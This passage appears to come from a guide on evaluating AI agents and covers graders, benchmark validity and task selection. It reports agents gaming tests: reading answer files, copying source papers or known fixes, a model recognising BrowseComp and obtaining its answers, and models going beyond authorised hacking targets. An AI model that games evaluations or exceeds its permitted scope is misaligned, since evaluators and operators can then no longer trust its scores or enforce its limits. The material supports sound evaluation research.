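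Quinn and colleagues then rewrote the rubric using their method, RubricForge, which shows a language model the grader's mistakes on trials with known outcomes and asks for a rubric that would avoid them. The new rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 on *τ-bench*, and to 22 on WebShop. The *τ-bench* reduction is a third, though they describe it as "roughly half as often", and a difference of three trials is too small to rule out chance. Adding four graded examples to the old rubric instead raised false passes on *τ-bench* to 17.

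The grader also missed most of the real successes, passing only 2 of 10 on *τ-bench* with either rubric. With the general rubric, it passed 11 of 62 trials, and 9 of those passes were wrong. These false passes nearly cancelled out the 8 missed successes, so the reported pass rate of 18% was close to the true rate of 16%.

The false-pass rate matters more once a team optimises against the grader. Suppose a grader passes every real success and a share f of the failures. An agent with a true success rate of s then gets a pass rate of

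s + f(1 − s)

WebShop's f of 0.49 means that 49% of failed attempts still pass. Agents that succeed 50% and 60% of the time therefore score about 75% and 80%, which halves the better agent's lead. If the weaker agent then learns to describe its failures more convincingly, and f rises to 0.8 for that agent alone, it scores 90% and overtakes the better one without completing any more purchases.

These false-pass rates come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which served as both agent and grader, and a stronger grader may make fewer such errors. On *τ-bench*, the general rubric's errors were concentrated in the airline tasks, where the grader passed 7 of 16 failed trials, compared with 2 of 36 in retail. The grader passed none of the failures among the longest third of transcripts, so transcript length doesn't explain the errors. A team that can look up the booking or the refund directly doesn't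 have to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

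## Agents that pass by a shortcut

A model that only answers questions can pass a task without the tested ability by guessing or remembering the answer from training. An agent can also search the web, read files and run programs during the test, so it may find the answer or a weakness in the grader even if nothing leaked into its training data and nobody tuned it on the suite. If it uses either to pass, the agent itself is the adversary in an adversarial Goodhart effect.

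Suppose the computer that runs the online shop's refund tasks also holds a file of the correct refunds. An agent that reads the file can pass all 100 tasks without understanding the refund policy. Its score would be no guide to how it treats real customers, because no file lists the correct refunds for them.

### When a score supports a claim about ability

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a score should count as evidence of a capability only if the test makes that capability necessary for success, a condition it calls protocol validity. The protocol is the whole procedure that leads from task to score, including the environment the agent works in, the information it can reach, the scoring rule, and any check that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. A test with well-written tasks and an accurate grader can therefore fail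 the condition if one misplaced file lets the agent pass without the capability.

Taken literally, the condition is so strict that a four-option multiple-choice test fails it, since a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. The practical question is how much of a score came from something other than the ability being tested.

Shao and colleagues trace a misleading score through three steps. First, the test contains an exposure, something that can raise the score without the intended capability, such as a published answer, a readable file of hidden tests, a predictable pattern in the tasks, feedback that reveals the target, or a grader that accepts invalid work. The agent then uses the exposure. Finally, the grader gives credit for the result, and people take the score as evidence of the capability.

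### The sorting-network task

AutoLab is a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. In one task, the agent must search for a sorting network for 16 inputs that uses as few comparators as possible. Each comparator compares the values at two fixed positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The network must sort the list whatever order it starts in. Four values need five comparators, and the best published network for 16 uses 60.

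The task's own metadata identified the 60-comparator network, which is publicly documented. The agent submitted that network, and its transcript shows no search. The grader gave the submission the full score of 1.0. Shao and colleagues judge this score misleading because the task was meant to measure skill at searching, and the agent had only reproduced a public design.

The grader made no mistake. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts any input, so a program can check a 16-input network completely by testing all 65,536 such sequences. But no check of the answer can show how the agent got it. Whether the agent looked the network up or remembered it from training, the score tells very little to someone with a design problem that has no published solution.

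To measure the inflation, Shao and colleagues compare two scores on the same task:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

If the agent scored 0.7 when it had to find a network by itself, G would be 0.3. They report no such score for the sorting network, so they can show that the result is misleading but not by how much. Blocking web access might not show whether the agent can find a network by itself, since it could have memorised the published one. For future tests, they recommend a new problem with no published answer.

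An available shortcut doesn't make a score misleading if the agent doesn't use it. In another AutoLab task, the expected results of a database operation were stored where the agent could read them, but it wrote a genuine program without looking at them. A score can also mislead when the agent has no strategy for passing. On WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, one agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped, and the grader gave its empty submission full marks.

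### The audit of 15 benchmarks

Shao and colleagues looked for these three steps in 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. A filter first picked out possible evidence, such as an agent opening a private file. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then judged each item. It could read the saved files but couldn't run anything or regrade the work. It had to cite evidence for each step, and a further check confirmed that the cited records existed.

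The two highest rates, 67.0% of Frontier Science transcripts (331 of 494) and 66.7% of AutoLab tasks (24 of 36), measure different things. Frontier Science is an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks, and the 494 transcripts are the passing ones from 960 trials by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. In most of the 331 flagged transcripts, the agent found the paper behind the task and copied its solution. If every flagged pass counted as a failure, the pass rate would drop from 51% to 17%. The AutoLab figure is the share of tasks that contained an exposure. Agents solved several of those tasks without a shortcut, so 66.7% isn't a rate of shortcut use.

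Outside Frontier Science and AutoLab, the audit found 76 positive cases in 1,855 transcripts, or about 4%. None of these groups had a rate above 21.7%, and five had no positive cases. The 4% figure doesn't describe agent benchmarks in general. In five groups, three of them from the SWE-bench family, the researchers audited only transcripts that already looked suspicious, which probably raised the rate. Four of the five groups with no positive cases came from internal suites that outsiders can't inspect.

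People found that the agent had copied from the source in 38 of 53 Frontier Science transcripts. The model judge caught 29 of these and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. It flagged 31 transcripts in all, fewer than the 38 that people identified, so the 67.0% may be too low. The judge agreed with every human label on 21 transcripts from MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research, including some in which the agent had opened a hidden file without using it. But the judge's settings and the review policy varied between batches, and GPT-5.5 had itself produced more than half of the Frontier Science transcripts.

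Shao and colleagues could calculate G in only five cases. Two come from EdgeBench, whose developers had published examples of shortcuts they found while building it.

| Case | Source of the inflation | G | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 | Rescoring with a check for valid submissions |
| EdgeBench | Loophole in the grading process | 0.86 | Developers' own figures |
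| EdgeBench | Feedback gave away hidden targets | 0.84 | Developers' own figures |
| MLS-Bench | Order of the variables gave away which caused which | 0.62 | A probe the researchers built, with and without the giveaway |
| Frontier Science | Source papers were available | 0.45 | Trials that didn't draw on the paper |

The range of 0.45 to 1.00 shows how large inflation can get in known cases, not the average for benchmarks or even for the tasks that the audit flagged. The Frontier Science figure is the most informative because it covers many ordinary trials. Answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the rest averaged 0.403. But agents were not randomly assigned to find the paper, and in trials where they searched well enough to find it, they might have scored higher anyway.

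### Using a shortcut without needing it

We can estimate G better by running the same model with and without access to the answers. Jain did this for Cursor, which makes coding tools, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. One harness left the web and the project's version history open. A stricter one removed the history and blocked the web, except for downloads of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting fell from 87.1% with the open harness to 73.0% with the stricter one, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

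Jain also had an AI agent audit the Opus 4.8 transcripts, and it concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful trials. Those trials account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but closing the routes lowered the model's score by only 14, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Treating every shortcut pass as a failure would therefore greatly understate its ability, and the same may be true of the 17% for Frontier Science.

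The inflation also changed the order of models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access and Opus 4.6 76.3%. Under the stricter harness, Composer scored 71.6% and Opus 76.1%. The finding is more credible because it reflects badly on Cursor's own model, though the company also used the post to promote its private benchmark. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, since telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer.

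### Rates that change from model to model

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing transcripts at Scale AI. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't properly solve the intended task. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the transcript shows a specific trick, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection between the trick and the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts by hand and agreed on 31, and the model judges matched their verdict on all 31.

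On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't credit the drops to better alignment, because they hadn't given every model the same access to the web and to version histories.

A new model's pass rate can drop because the model has stopped taking shortcuts. Fable 5 passed 13 of the compared tasks that Fable 5.1 did not, and it used a violation on 12 of them. The audit covers only passes, so it leaves out Fable 5.1's attempts at these tasks. This explains little of the fall in the violation rate between the two models, since Fable 5 still used a violation on 67% of the remaining 36 tasks.

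Government testers have found much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Successful cheating appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs for two public benchmarks, depending on the method, and in 4.8% for an internal test of hacking skill. These figures are lower bounds on the share of all trials with successful cheating, whereas Luo and colleagues measure the share of passed tasks in which at least one attempt broke the rules. The models and the access they had also differed, so the figures don't contradict each other.

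Blocking one shortcut may leave another open. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task so that an agent could no longer get protected material from the version history, and replaying the old transcript confirmed that this route was closed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts read protected material. After they removed the copy, no later attempt reached protected material. In another task, three models had passed by retrieving a published description of a robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers blocked web access, each model made three more attempts, and only one of the nine passed.

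### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

A test of web browsing can't block access to the web. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions that require an agent to search the web for hard-to-find information. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the answers.

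Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model records the correction, dated 6 March. An improved detection method had found "unintended solutions" that the original one missed. Anthropic handled them differently in its two setups:

- With a single agent, it marked three more solutions wrong without rerunning the questions. The score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.
- With one agent directing several others, it found 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaked sources and ran those questions again. The system still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

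If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the second score would have been 85.94%. G is 1 − 8/11, or about 0.27, on those 11 questions, but only 0.0024 over the whole benchmark, which is too little to matter in most comparisons between models. The correction may be incomplete, since Anthropic rechecked only the best of its single-agent configurations and its first detection method had already missed cases. The changelog also doesn't separate answers the model got by recognising the test from answers it found by other unintended routes.

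### Cheating, a badly specified task or competence

A student who finds the answer key to an exam and copies it is cheating. It is less clear whether an agent that does something similar is cheating, because nobody may have told it the key was off limits, and its users may want it to find documents.

A shortcut is most clearly cheating when the agent breaks a stated rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with a defined target and a list of prohibited actions. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behaviour sometimes tried to go outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempts was 14.1%. AISI says that, as far as it knows, none of these attempts has inflated its published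 results. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test entered computer systems outside the test. OpenAI designed an evaluation with one of these incidents in mind, and on it GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone. When its testers asked models about their prohibited actions, the models described the actions as wrong less than half the time and often as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it intended. When an agent breaks a rule, the score overstates its skill and hides behaviour that an employer would want to know about.

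Sometimes the fault is clearly in the task. The sorting-network task asked for a search but included a pointer to the answer. In a case from Luo and colleagues, an agent wrote all seven requested tests and they ran correctly, but it put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one. Luo and colleagues counted the pass as unearned but not as a violation, since the agent had gained nothing by a trick. The score is misleading here because it implies that the agent met a requirement it didn't meet.

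Looking up an answer is sometimes legitimate. A programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should normally use the fix, and Jain accepts that open access is a fair part of some tests. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, build this into their audit. Before flagging an answer because its transcript shows no calculation, their model judges must check whether the task required one, and they clear the agent if the task allowed a direct answer. Only 19 of the 84 passes they examined met all the audit's criteria. Those criteria include a similar score on repeated runs, so most of the other 65 may have fallen short for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

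Even when looking up the answer is competent work, the score can mislead about how the agent will perform outside the test, where there is no published fix for a new bug or answer key for a new research question. A pass that depends on looking up the answer is good evidence that the agent can find existing answers, and a benchmark could report it as that, but it is little evidence that the agent can solve a problem for the first time. This is why Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. Under that definition, a tester can correct a score without first deciding what the agent intended.

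Intent still matters in deciding a penalty. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, separates shortcuts that a model finds from cheating by the people who submit it. If a model finds a solution online, the trial scores zero. If the submitter gave the agent information about specific tasks, the whole submission is removed, as happened to a company that had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent.

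### How to score a trial that used a shortcut

Scoring a trial as zero when the agent passed by a shortcut is simple, but it assumes the agent would have failed without the shortcut. Opus 4.6 got 8 of its 11 BrowseComp questions right on the second attempt. Leaving the trial out avoids that assumption but can remove most of the evidence about the hardest tasks. Counting it as a pass gives the agent credit for work it may not be able to do.

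The choice of how to score cheating attempts can affect a result more than any difference between models. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) and left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes raised it past 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

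## Choosing and renewing tasks so that scores still separate systems

Even if no answers leak and no agent takes a shortcut, a suite stops separating agents once they all pass the same tasks. Past results show which tasks still separate agents and which a team should repair or replace.

### Ten tasks and three agents

Suppose the online shop has three versions of its support agent: last year's, the current one and a candidate for release. The team runs each of ten tasks ten times with each version. It uses the share of a task's 30 trials that failed as a rough measure of difficulty, and the candidate's passes minus those of last year's version as a rough measure of discrimination.

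| Task | Last year's | Current | Candidate | Trials failed | Candidate minus last year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund a whole order | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 2. Say when a refund will arrive | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 3. Refuse a refund after the deadline | 5 | 8 | 9 | 27% | +4 |
| 4. Refund one item out of three | 4 | 7 | 9 | 33% | +5 |
| 5. Refund an order paid for with two cards | 1 | 4 | 8 | 57% | +7 |
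| 6. Refund half an order bought with a discount code | 0 | 2 | 6 | 73% | +6 |
| 7. Refund to a gift card | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 8. Refund a purchase in a foreign currency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 9. Deal with a parcel sent to the wrong address | 6 | 5 | 6 | 43% | 0 |
| 10. Refund "the blue one" | 8 | 5 | 2 | 50% | −6 |

Across all ten tasks, the versions score 44%, 51% and 60%.

Every version always passes tasks 1 and 2. Before moving them to the regression suite, the team should give each grader a deliberately wrong result, such as a database without the refund, because a grader that accepts anything also produces a perfect score. Every version always fails tasks 7 and 8. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for such tasks, meaning a known working output that passes all the graders. If the grader rejects a correct gift-card refund, task 7 is broken. If a correct foreign-currency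 refund passes, task 8 is sound but too hard for now, and the team can keep it for later versions.

Task 9 has a middling pass rate but doesn't separate the versions, and on task 10 the newest version does worst. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled. The transcripts for task 10 might show that the newest version asks which blue item the customer means, and that the grader counts this as a failure. But the newest version may really have become worse at vague requests, in which case the team needs task 10 more than any other. This measure of discrimination assumes that the overall ranking is right, so if a team deletes every task that disagrees with the ranking, the remaining suite can only confirm it.

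A filter for pass rates between 30% and 70% would keep tasks 4, 5, 9 and 10. On those four, the candidate leads the current version by 10 points, and chance variation between trials gives that lead a standard error of 10 points. On tasks 3 to 6, the lead is 27.5 points with a standard error of about 9. Both selections cost 40 trials per version, but only the second shows a clear difference. (The 27.5 points are somewhat flattering. The team chose those tasks because they separated the versions in these very trials, and some of that separation was luck, so it should confirm the lead with fresh trials.)

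### Adding harder tasks

Tasks 3 to 6 also cover a range of difficulty. When a later version always passes tasks 3 and 4, the team can still measure improvement on tasks 5 and 6 while it writes harder ones.

Measuring a new task's difficulty normally requires running agents on it. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the difficulty of coding tasks from the issue, the original fix, the tests and the surrounding code. They scored their predictions by how often a randomly chosen pass had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average pass rate. On an unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, its best score was 0.70, while a model fitted to the real results scored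 0.91. Such predictions can help a team decide which draft tasks to finish, but they can't replace trial runs.

A task's difficulty also depends on the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a new harness can change which tasks an agent solves without making it better overall. It estimates an 84% probability that these task-by-task effects are larger for harnesses than for models. Ge and colleagues found that adding an ability score for the model to one for the harness predicted the results of new pairings almost as well as a statistical model fitted to all the data. But both methods give each agent a single overall ability, so neither could have detected task-by-task effects. Re-estimating difficulties after a change of harness is therefore safer.

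Selecting tasks also saves money. Ndzomga's filter, which keeps tasks of medium difficulty, removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven agent benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, it would cut about $95 from the $163 cost of a typical run. The first selection requires full runs from five to ten agents. After that, Ndzomga recommends an occasional full run, and a new selection if the rank correlation between the short and full versions falls below 0.75.

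### Letting each answer choose the next task

A fixed selection of tasks measures some agents more precisely than others, because a task is most informative when its difficulty matches the agent's ability. Adaptive testing, a method from educational testing, chooses each task based on the agent's earlier results. Suppose five refund tasks have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each has a discrimination of 1. The tester initially assumes that the agent's ability is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

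1. The tester runs the task that gives the most information at the current estimate. At an ability of 0, this is the task with difficulty 0.
2. The agent passes, and the estimate rises to 0.40.
3. The most informative remaining task now has difficulty 1. The agent fails it, and the estimate drops to 0.16.
4. The task with difficulty −1 comes next. The tester continues until the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

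Hofmann and colleagues call their version Fluid Benchmarking. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the public results of 102 language models, then tested six other models at many points during training. To check validity, they measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average distance was 10.1 places for Fluid Benchmarking and 20.0 for plain accuracy on random questions. With 500 questions, the distances were 8.3 and 9.1, so the method helps most when few questions are used.

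Much of that gain came from the scoring. Giving credit according to each question's difficulty and discrimination cut the distance from 20.0 to 14.1 even with randomly chosen questions. Adaptive choice did more to steady the scores from one stage of training to the next. It also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a set of 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 in a random set. When the test could stop as soon as it was precise enough, the number of HellaSwag questions it used ranged from about 20 early in one model's training to more than 80 midway.

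The method behind these savings gives different models different questions, so their results can't simply be compared question by question. It also requires earlier results for every task, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a new benchmark may have none. Leaks could also do more damage, because Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same question and will tend to give strong models the same few hard, highly discriminating ones. Training on a small part of the collection could therefore raise a score a great deal.

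Studies of agents in 2026 found smaller benefits from adaptive task selection. Ge and colleagues tested 30 pairings of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified, first predicting each pairing's ability from its model and its harness. This prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about 10 random tasks. After about 40 tasks, adaptive and random selection did about equally well.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of its 519 questions takes about three hours. They estimated the difficulty of each question from 287 runs, then tried to reproduce the overall pass rates of the next 287 runs using fewer questions. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

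| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set spread across difficulties | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability per run | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 |

Adaptive testing that estimated a single ability for each run did worse than random questions at the smallest budgets. A version that estimated several abilities did better than random at every budget, with an error of 1.03 points at 200 questions. The team still deployed the fixed sets, because all the questions can be run at once instead of waiting for each answer, and because every release is tested on the same questions, which makes a new failure easier to trace. With average errors of about a point, none of these short tests can confirm a one-point difference between two releases. The study also didn't measure how many regressions a short test would miss.

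### How difficulty estimates age

Estimates of a question's difficulty depend on which agents were tested. If every agent failed a question, it gets the same maximum difficulty as all the other questions that every agent failed. Hofmann and colleagues warn that a stronger model will quickly reach these questions, which the estimates don't distinguish. Ndzomga likewise found that sudden jumps in ability make a selection of questions less useful faster than gradual progress does.

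The age of past runs matters less when the agent changes slowly. She and Lin got nearly the same error from one day of past runs as from four weeks, and their fixed set of tasks worked almost as well on five other families of agent. They attribute the similar error partly to the product being mature, and recommend making new estimates after any major change to the models, prompts or tools.

The requests agents receive also change over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) held the model fixed and sorted test questions by date. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on recent news questions than on old ones but worse on recent scientific citations. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting next month's accuracy more than doubled when the latest available results were 12 months old instead of one month old. A suite written two years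 ago may therefore mismeasure how well an agent handles today's requests, even if nobody has tuned on it.

Tuning can also distort the estimate. If the shop's team tunes its system only on the fixed set of 200 tasks, the system will get better at those but may not improve on the other 319. The formula that infers the full score from the 200 will then overestimate it. An occasional full run would reveal this, because the team has not tuned on the other 319.

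### Tasks with dates

A test can avoid leaked answers by using material that appeared after the model's training data ended. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming-contest problems published since May 2023 and records their dates, so a tester can score each model only on problems newer than its training data. In early results, the model Codestral solved 36.5% of problems published before February 2024 but only 28.3% of those published afterwards. *LiveBench* (2024) describes replacing about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, which would require about 2,000 new questions a year, though the second update replaced only 132.

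*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) applied the idea to agents that repair crashes in an operating-system kernel. Their patches more often nearly matched the developers' own fix when the bug predated the model's cutoff, which suggests some recall. But a drop in scores doesn't always come at the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) examined a DeepSeek model with a July 2024 cutoff on LiveCodeBench. The clearest signs were at April and May, and the overall effect was too uncertain to count as a detection. Later contests can also be harder, and a model's cutoff date is often approximate.

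Regularly replacing questions protects a benchmark's validity, but the new questions must also be harder if scores are to keep separating systems. LiveBench's top scores, for example, were still tightly clustered when Akhtar and colleagues studied it.

Product teams have an advantage here. The shop receives new requests every week, most of them newer than any model's training data, and they reflect its actual mix of customers. The effort goes into deciding the correct outcome for each request and removing personal details.

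### Variants of old tasks

A tester can have a language model rewrite existing material instead of waiting for new material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects recall. Eight models answered 1,643 multi-step questions made from mathematics and physics papers, and scored about 2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the same kind of papers, scores mostly fell after the cutoff, with three models losing between 3.5 and 5.3 points on one set. Rewording LiveCodeBench problems also removed the drop seen in the originals.

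Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting disguises the source enough that models no longer recognise it. Variants are therefore an easy defence against memorised answers, since human checks rejected only 47 of the 1,690 questions they first generated. But they are poor at detecting contamination, because similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that the sources were absent from training. The paper comparison also has a weakness, because a multi-step question tests reasoning, while filling in a missing word mainly tests recall.

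For product suites, *AI Evals* recommends choosing a few dimensions, such as the type of problem and the customer's mood, and writing 20 combinations by hand. A model can then produce more combinations and turn each into a request. This gives more variety than asking the model directly for "test queries", but you can't tell from invented requests how common a problem is. Variants of a task also tend to test the same skills as the original, so an agent that can do one refund task may pass every variant of it.

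### Tasks written against a model or kept secret

Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, collects harder tasks by having people write examples that a current model gets wrong. Other people check that each example has a clear answer, and later rounds use newer models. The method takes people's time, and more of it as failures become harder to find.

This method biases any comparison that includes the model the writers worked against. Suppose two equally good agents each pass 70% of requests and fail independently. If people collect only requests that the first agent failed, its recorded score on them is 0%, while the second agent passes 70%. Real agents share many weaknesses, so the gap would usually be smaller, but only agents that played no part in the collection can be compared fairly. As with *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the scores don't estimate performance on ordinary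 work.

Rotating hidden subsets of tasks slows down both leaks and tuning. An evaluator might write 600 tasks, use 100 each quarter and publish them afterwards, so that outsiders can check the old tasks while the next ones stay secret. The evaluator has to write six times as many tasks at the start as one quarter needs, and the supply lasts 18 months. Truong and colleagues' analysis of secret draws suggests that the protection weakens as developers see more draws. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the hidden tasks to its developer's servers. Difficulty will vary a little between the quarterly sets, which looks like a change in the agent.

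Experts can write private tasks that are harder and closer to real work than most public material, but these tasks are also the most expensive to produce. FrontierCode's tasks took maintainers more than 6,000 hours in all, and Cognition released a harder version four months later. If the tasks stay private, outsiders can't check them for faults like the ones in SWE-bench Pro. Akhtar and colleagues had too few private benchmarks to tell whether secrecy delays saturation.

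### Comparing scores after the tasks change

When a suite changes, its pass rate can fall because the agent got worse or because the tasks got harder. Running the same unchanged agent on both suites separates the two explanations. Suppose the shop's current agent passes 80% of the old suite and 60% of the new one. Its odds of passing fall from 4 to 1.5, so the new tasks divide the odds by about 2.7. If the next version passes 70% of the new suite, its odds are 2.33. Multiplying by 2.7 gives about 6.2, or a score of 86% on the old suite. This assumes that the tasks within each suite are about equally hard. Adding the 20-point difference instead would give 90%, and would give an impossible 105% for an agent that scored 85% on the new suite.

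Another approach keeps some anchor tasks in both suites. The tester uses results on the anchors to place the agent on the old scale, then uses the agent's ability to estimate how hard the new tasks are. If the team has tuned on the anchors, the tester overestimates both the agent's ability and the difficulty of the new tasks, and records progress that never happened. Using a frozen copy of an old agent avoids this problem, provided its model is still available.

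According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks by comparing results where the same models were tested on more than one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the logistic formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks.

A benchmark's slope corresponds to a task's discrimination. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML covers a wider range.

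Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two. The data alone can't fix the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end give little information about ability.

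*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, acknowledges that new benchmarks probably look harder than they are because few models have done well on them yet. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but Claude models did better than that number predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, scores each model on four abilities instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

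The size of a gain is harder to interpret than the order of two models. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores, as they do for IQ. The index can still rank models when the benchmarks change, but the objection weakens claims that progress has sped up or slowed down.

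Husain and Shankar see no need for any of this in a product suite. In their view, the suite exists to give the team new challenges, and product measures such as revenue can track long-term progress. This is reasonable for most teams, which need to know whether this week's version beats last week's and can run both on the same tasks. But prices and seasons also affect revenue. If managers are going to plot the pass rate over a year anyway, running the old agent once on each new suite takes little extra work and makes the scores comparable across suites.

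### Writing tasks before or after a failure

Anthropic recommends what it calls eval-driven development, in which a team writes tasks for a planned capability before the agent can do them, then improves the agent until it passes. Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" when asked whether teams should work this way. They argue that language models can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict, so a team should write graders for errors it has found rather than imagined.

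In practice the two positions overlap. Anthropic also tells teams to take their first tasks from bug reports and support requests, and Husain and Shankar allow an exception where success is clear in advance, such as a rule never to mention competitors. They disagree mainly about new features, which have no failures to study yet. Anthropic argues that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in an unusual case, and that writing the task forces them to agree. Husain and Shankar reply in effect that people change their minds about what counts as good once they read real outputs, which they call "criteria drift".

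A team that writes its tasks before seeing real requests may tune its system to a guess about what users will ask. For example, a shop might write 30 gift-card tasks in which the customer always quotes the card number, and tune its agent until it passes them all. After launch, many customers have deleted the email with the number, and the agent can't handle their requests. The 100% pass rate didn't reveal this problem because no task tested for it. For a new feature, it makes sense to write a few tasks early and replace them with real requests as soon as those arrive.

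Tasks based on observed failures test real problems, but only the ones somebody noticed. If a customer gives up without complaining, the failure never becomes a task. A team that reviews only complaints about late refunds may make the agent faster and never learn that it quotes the wrong policy. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend including some random transcripts in every batch that people review.

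Choosing tasks that an agent has failed also exaggerates improvement. Suppose the shop builds 50 tasks from requests that its agent failed once, and the agent would pass each of them 60% of the time on another attempt. The unchanged agent will score about 60% on the new suite. A team that counts the original failures as a score of zero will credit its latest prompt with a 60-point gain. To get a true baseline, the team should run the agent several times on the new tasks before changing it.

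## Checking the suite against transcripts, human judgement and real use

A suite whose tasks distinguish well between agents can still grade them wrongly. The pass rate goes up whether an agent has improved or has only learned to satisfy a faulty grader, so a team has to look for evidence outside the score. Solving the tasks by hand takes the least effort, and finding out what happened to real customers takes the most.

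### Reference solutions and their limits

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, even those that some agents already pass. The solution shows that the task is possible and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. Anthropic also suggests asking whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and whether they could pass the task themselves.

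A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. Anthropic mentions this fault in connection with an audit of Terminal-Bench. The task's author knows the location, so their own solution passes and the fault stays hidden. A solution written by someone who hasn't seen the tests is a safer check.

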